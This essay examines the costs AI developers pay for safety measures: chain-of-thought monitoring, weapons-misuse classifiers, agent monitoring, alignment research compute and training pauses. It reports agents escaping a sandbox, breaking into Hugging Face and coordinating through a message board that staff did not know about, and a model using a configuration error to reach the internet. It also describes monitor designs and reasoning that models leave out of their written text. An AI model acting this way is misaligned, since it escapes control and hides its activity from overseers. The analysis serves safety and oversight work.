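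Amplified supervision is most likely to pay for itself where the outcome matters to the buyer but arrives too late, or costs too much, to train on. In drug development, for example, a clinical trial takes years, so no AI developer can run one for each training attempt, yet a company that chooses the wrong drug target loses a great deal of money. The company's scientists can check some of the AI's reasoning in the meantime, and regulators will check more of it later. Such buyers notice more errors than a casual user would, so they would pay for more supervision, but only to avoid errors that their scientists, regulators or the eventual trial could reveal.

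## What developers spend on compute that buys safety without capability

Buyers have no reason to pay for removing errors that nobody around them could discover, so a developer who wants that kind of supervision has to pay for it. Developers already pay for filters that block dangerous requests and monitors that read a model's reasoning, though neither gives the customer a better answer. How much they spend on these measures, and what made them start, is the most direct evidence of how they would treat the extra cost of amplification when customers don't value it.

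### The monitorability tax

One model can monitor another by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes out, for signs of misbehaviour such as a plan to cheat on a test. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as misbehaviour. In almost every setting OpenAI studied, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only the model's actions and answers.

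OpenAI expected that larger models might be harder to monitor than smaller models of equal capability. A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. To test this, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pre-training compute varied by a factor of about 100, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the models' monitorability at settings where their average scores on three standard tests were equal.

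Monitorability scores came from a suite of 13 evaluations. In some, researchers changed something about the task, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor had to work out why the model's behaviour changed. In others, experts had listed the few possible ways to solve a problem, and the monitor had to identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program exploited a flaw in its tests. The score is the share of relevant cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears, so a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72.

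OpenAI found that a developer can generally get about the same capability from a smaller model at higher effort as from a large model at low effort, and that the smaller model is easier to monitor. The extra inference compute this takes is the monitorability tax. The tax can also take the form of lost capability, because spending the same extra compute on more effort from the large model would produce a slightly more capable system, though one that is much harder to monitor.

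The compute for an answer is roughly proportional to the model's size times the number of tokens it writes. Suppose the large model has ten times as many parameters and answers in 1,000 tokens, while the small one needs 15,000 tokens to do as well. The small model then uses 50% more compute. Even if it writes three times as fast, customers wait five times as long for its answer. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison but noted that it could affect a developer's decision.

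The experiment used only one training run per model, and one of the middle-sized models fits the trend poorly. The capability tests also resembled the tasks the models had trained on. If small models do worse on unfamiliar tasks, as distilled models often seem to, the tax on real products could be higher.

OpenAI also varied the compute it gave the monitor. Monitors generally became more accurate as they reasoned longer, and they improved faster when they could see the chain of thought. These results come close to the chart of safety against compute that a developer would need to sell supervision the way it sells reasoning. OpenAI also tried asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind the reply. This improved monitorability, and a developer has to pay for it only when something needs a closer look.

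### A frontier model that was harder to monitor

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that this tax might become necessary as models improved and companies used them in higher-stakes settings. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the model card, quoted by The Stack, OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" and describes lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning can't fully explain the decrease.

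The model may be harder to monitor partly because of a technique that saves compute. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a design that leaves some of the model's reasoning steps out of its written text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said the original report had caused undue alarm and that the company had limited the technique. If OpenAI did this to keep the reasoning readable, it gave up some efficiency for safety. The model it released was still harder to monitor than the one before. There seems to be no public case of a developer choosing a smaller model at higher effort because it was easier to monitor.

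OpenAI instead spent more on monitoring the less readable model, adding monitoring to all tool-using inference in Astra's external deployment "with significant compute cost". This makes commercial sense because a smaller model would have lacked some of the capability that customers pay for, while a monitor leaves the answer unchanged. A frontier developer will probably accept extra spending on compute more readily than an equivalent loss of capability.

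Readable reasoning could still gain some market value. OpenAI now publishes monitorability results for its models, going back to o3, and has released data and code so that other developers can do the same. If a bank or a regulator began to compare these results, developers would have a reason to spend money on improving them.

### How the cost of classifiers fell

A safety classifier is a separate program that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks dangerous content. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These classifiers don't make the model more useful to ordinary customers, and they sometimes block harmless requests.

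Early safety classifiers took a lot of compute. Anthropic found that using its small model Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen traffic for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised inference costs by about 25%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first prototype of a more robust system also had high overhead and refused too many harmless requests. The updated version added 23.7% to compute costs and refused a further 0.38% of harmless queries. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 86% to 4.4%.

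Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how the compute overhead then fell. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks on inputs and outputs with one classifier that reads the whole exchange. This cut successful attacks by more than half but added 50% to compute. The company then added a first check that uses less compute, so that the classifier reads only the exchanges this check flags. In the final version, the first check is a probe that adds almost no compute because it reuses computations the model has already made while writing its answer.

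If the first stage costs c₁ as a share of the model's own compute, the second costs c₂, and the first sends on a share q of exchanges, the total is

overhead = c₁ + q × c₂

Anthropic estimates the final system's compute overhead at roughly 1% on Claude Opus 4 traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that overhead fell more than 40-fold, which fits a drop from 50% to about 1%. The first stage adds almost no compute, and the second would add 50% if it ran on every exchange, so a 1% overhead lets the system send about one exchange in 50 to the second stage. In a trial on live traffic, the system flagged only 0.05% of queries. It was also harder to defeat, with one high-risk vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts.

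Anthropic spent $2.38 billion serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. A 23.7% overhead on that spending would have cost about $560 million, and a 1% overhead about $24 million. The company describes the original overhead as a drawback that made its models more expensive to use, and it went on to build a system with about a twentieth of the overhead and far fewer wrongful refusals. When a safety measure brings no commercial return, developers have a strong reason to look for a cheaper way to get the same protection.

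Amplification's compute needs might not fall in the same way. A two-stage system saves compute only if the first stage picks out the cases that need a closer look. Requests for help with weapons are rare, and a probe can detect them from the model's internal activations. A persuasive but mistaken comparison of two transit systems may look just like a sound one, so a low-compute check would have little basis for sending it to the overseer. The developer could still send the overseer a random sample, as in the 10% calculation for amplified evaluation, but would then need a good low-compute way to score everything else.

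### Monitoring agents for about 20%

Checking whether an agent is staying within its authority takes more compute, because the evidence may be spread over many steps. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor for the coding agents its own staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the GPT-5.4 Thinking model read each agent's reasoning and tool use after a session ended and sent suspicious cases for human review. OpenAI also monitored its frontier reinforcement learning runs, but its monitoring didn't cover all the training and inference in which models used tools.

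In July, OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment during a test of hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. The agents had been working together for months through notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said it was putting significantly more compute into reading chains of thought.

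OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, whose first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every token and passes possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more compute than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work.

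OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all of Astra's inference with tools. The company estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads.

The 20% overhead is twice the 10% that Leike thought a developer might be unable to afford, and twice the target for iterated amplification. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and that OpenAI wouldn't pass it on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The overhead is less than 20% of the company's total compute, because much of that compute lies outside the monitoring system. If monitored inference were 30% of the total, the overhead would be 6%.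 OpenAI didn't disclose the actual share.

The promise about customers also came before OpenAI extended monitoring to their use of Astra. Monitoring customers adds a cost to every request that involves tools, so it is a performance tax in Leike's sense, though OpenAI could recover some or all of that cost through Astra's price. The internal monitoring is closer to amplified evaluation, which adds nothing to the cost of running the finished model.

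OpenAI's monitoring overhead is about 20 times that of Anthropic's classifiers, although both systems use the model's internal activity to decide what needs a closer look. Much of the difference is probably due to the task. A classifier can judge a short exchange by its subject, whereas an investigator may have to follow an agent through hundreds of actions and work out what it had permission to do. Amplified supervision is more like the investigator's task, so 20% is probably a better guide to its overhead than 1%. But OpenAI's monitors look for misconduct and don't have to decide whether a difficult answer is correct, so an overseer that judges the quality of the work could need considerably more compute.

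### Compute reserved for alignment research

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team doing this work. In May 2024, people familiar with the team told Fortune that its budget had never come close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike resigned the same month and wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The work had no customers, and OpenAI published no timetable that outsiders could use to check whether it was keeping its promise.

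Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share of the company's compute would have shrunk as the total grew, because the 20% applied only to compute OpenAI had already secured. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 units and later has 1,000, the share falls to 2%.

More recently, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The same share of the company's $5.93 billion of research compute in the first half of the year would be about $356 million. This figure is rough because one week may not be typical, and "AI research and development compute" may not cover the same spending as "research compute". Adding amplified supervision at 10% of the research compute budget could more than double Anthropic's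 spending on safety compute.

#### Taking the compute from customers or from research

Proposals for larger safety budgets differ over where the compute should come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much customers lose and how long each new capability can be delayed. Taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which gives safety research more time but also postpones the benefits to customers. The better source depends on how much customers would gain once the lab reaches its target frontier.

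In the model's baseline version, moving compute from customers to safety early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Cutting capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These numbers depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research works, which nobody can yet measure. Gan also finds that a lab loses little by committing to a fixed share before it knows which safety methods will succeed, unless safety work also advances capability.

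A regulator sets the terms in this model, so the model can help assess a mandatory share but can't predict what a lab would do in competition with others. OpenAI's internal monitoring uses compute that could have gone to research, and its monitoring of Astra's customers uses compute that could have served more requests.

#### Automated alignment research

Developers can also spend inference compute on AI systems that do safety research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings on a common forum. In 800 hours of combined work, they closed 97% of the performance gap they were meant to reduce, compared with the 23% that two human researchers closed in a week.

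The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 per agent-hour. Leike would accept using 10 or 100 times as much compute for alignment research, which would have raised the project's cost to $180,000 or $1.8 million. Both are tiny next to Anthropic's research budget. But a thousand such projects at 100 times the compute would cost $1.8 billion, about 30% of what the company spent on research compute in six months. A hundredfold increase is therefore affordable for a few important projects but not for a large research programme.

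The project also had a numerical measure of success, so the agents could tell whether an idea had worked. Much alignment research has no such measure, so the developer would need some form of amplified oversight to judge the results. Apart from safety, Anthropic has a commercial reason to get better at running research agents. It is delegating more and more of its AI development to AI systems, and *When AI builds itself* says this is speeding up the company's work. A lab that already runs these agents for capability research can use them for safety without building a new system, though the two kinds of research then compete for the same chips.

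### Costs paid in time

A developer can also accept slower work in exchange for safety. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from staff use to test it further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company gave up "internal acceleration" to do this. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news.

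The delays grew after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. In mid-August many of Astra's workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work. OpenAI says these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

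A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

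The two pauses total 25 days. If a tenfold overhead puts a developer a year behind, as assumed earlier, a 25-day delay is equivalent to an overhead of about 17%. This comparison is rough because other research continued during the pauses, which makes the real loss smaller, and some workloads stayed suspended after the pauses ended, which makes it larger.

OpenAI accepted a delay that Anthropic, its closest rival, publicly declined in August. Anthropic argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue without slowing down, and pointed to a 186-page risk report.

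### What the developers got in return

None of these measures improves a customer's answer, but most could still benefit the company that pays for them:

| Measure | Reported cost | Did a developer pay it? | Possible return to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model with more readable reasoning | More inference compute or slightly less capability | No public case | Little, unless buyers compare monitorability scores |
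| Classifiers against weapons misuse | 23.7% in 2025, later about 1% | Yes, at about 1% on live traffic | Can release more capable models |
| Monitoring of internal agents | About 20% of monitored inference | Yes, widely since August 2026 | Fewer break-ins and less damage to its own systems |
| Monitoring of customers' use of Astra | "Significant" | Yes, since September 2026 | Can release Astra, fewer incidents |
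| Alignment research at Anthropic | About 6% of research compute in one week | Yes | Better-behaved models, reputation |
| Training pauses at OpenAI | 25 days | Yes | Safer research systems, reputation |

The largest return on safety compute may be that it lets the developer release a model. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra because the model had reached the Critical level of its framework. If a company refuses to sell a model without certain safeguards, all of the model's revenue depends on them, and they cost little by comparison. For example, suppose a model brings in $5 billion and takes $1 billion of inference to run. Monitoring that adds 20% to the inference bill costs $200 million and leaves $3.8 billion before other expenses. The monitoring doesn't improve the answers customers get, but the developer couldn't sell the model without it. This return lasts only as long as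 the company keeps to its rule, and OpenAI was already revising its framework when it announced the new monitoring.

Spending on safety can also save a developer money by preventing incidents, because an escaped agent can be expensive. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost to OpenAI in the millions within a month. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any that suffered damage might seek compensation. Avoiding a loss of a few million dollars wouldn't justify a 20% overhead on a large share of frontier research, but reducing the risk of a much worse incident might.

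In March, OpenAI already had a model that could read agents' reasoning, but the company required full coverage only after the attack. That fits the view that developers adopt a measure once its return exceeds its cost. It also fits a developer that cares about safety for its own sake and had just learned that the danger was greater than it thought. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the second explanation in remarks quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, saying that safety mattered more than any company's momentum and that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring. Both motives would have led to the same decision in August, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

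Regulation probably played a smaller part, at least in the United States. In September, leading technology companies signed a White House agreement that encourages them to monitor models during training and to use an external auditor. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that the agreement's backers called it morally binding and that President Trump opposes AI regulations. OpenAI had announced its monitoring a month earlier, though it may have hoped to influence what the government did next.

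Public opinion may matter more, because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares. In a poll cited by The National, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Either company could reasonably spend money to show investors that its agents won't cause another scandal. Safeguards it can announce would do this better than improved training signals that outsiders can't see.

OpenAI didn't obviously lose customers by slowing down. Mowshowitz attributed part of Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to strong competition from OpenAI, which was pausing its training in those same months. But Altman said the August pause would affect later releases, so any loss of sales would come after the third quarter. OpenAI has also carried the 20% overhead for only a few months. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the company's effort looked genuine but said how long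 it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify.

Outsiders can so far verify only part of it. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every one that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups said in October that they hadn't verified the fixes.
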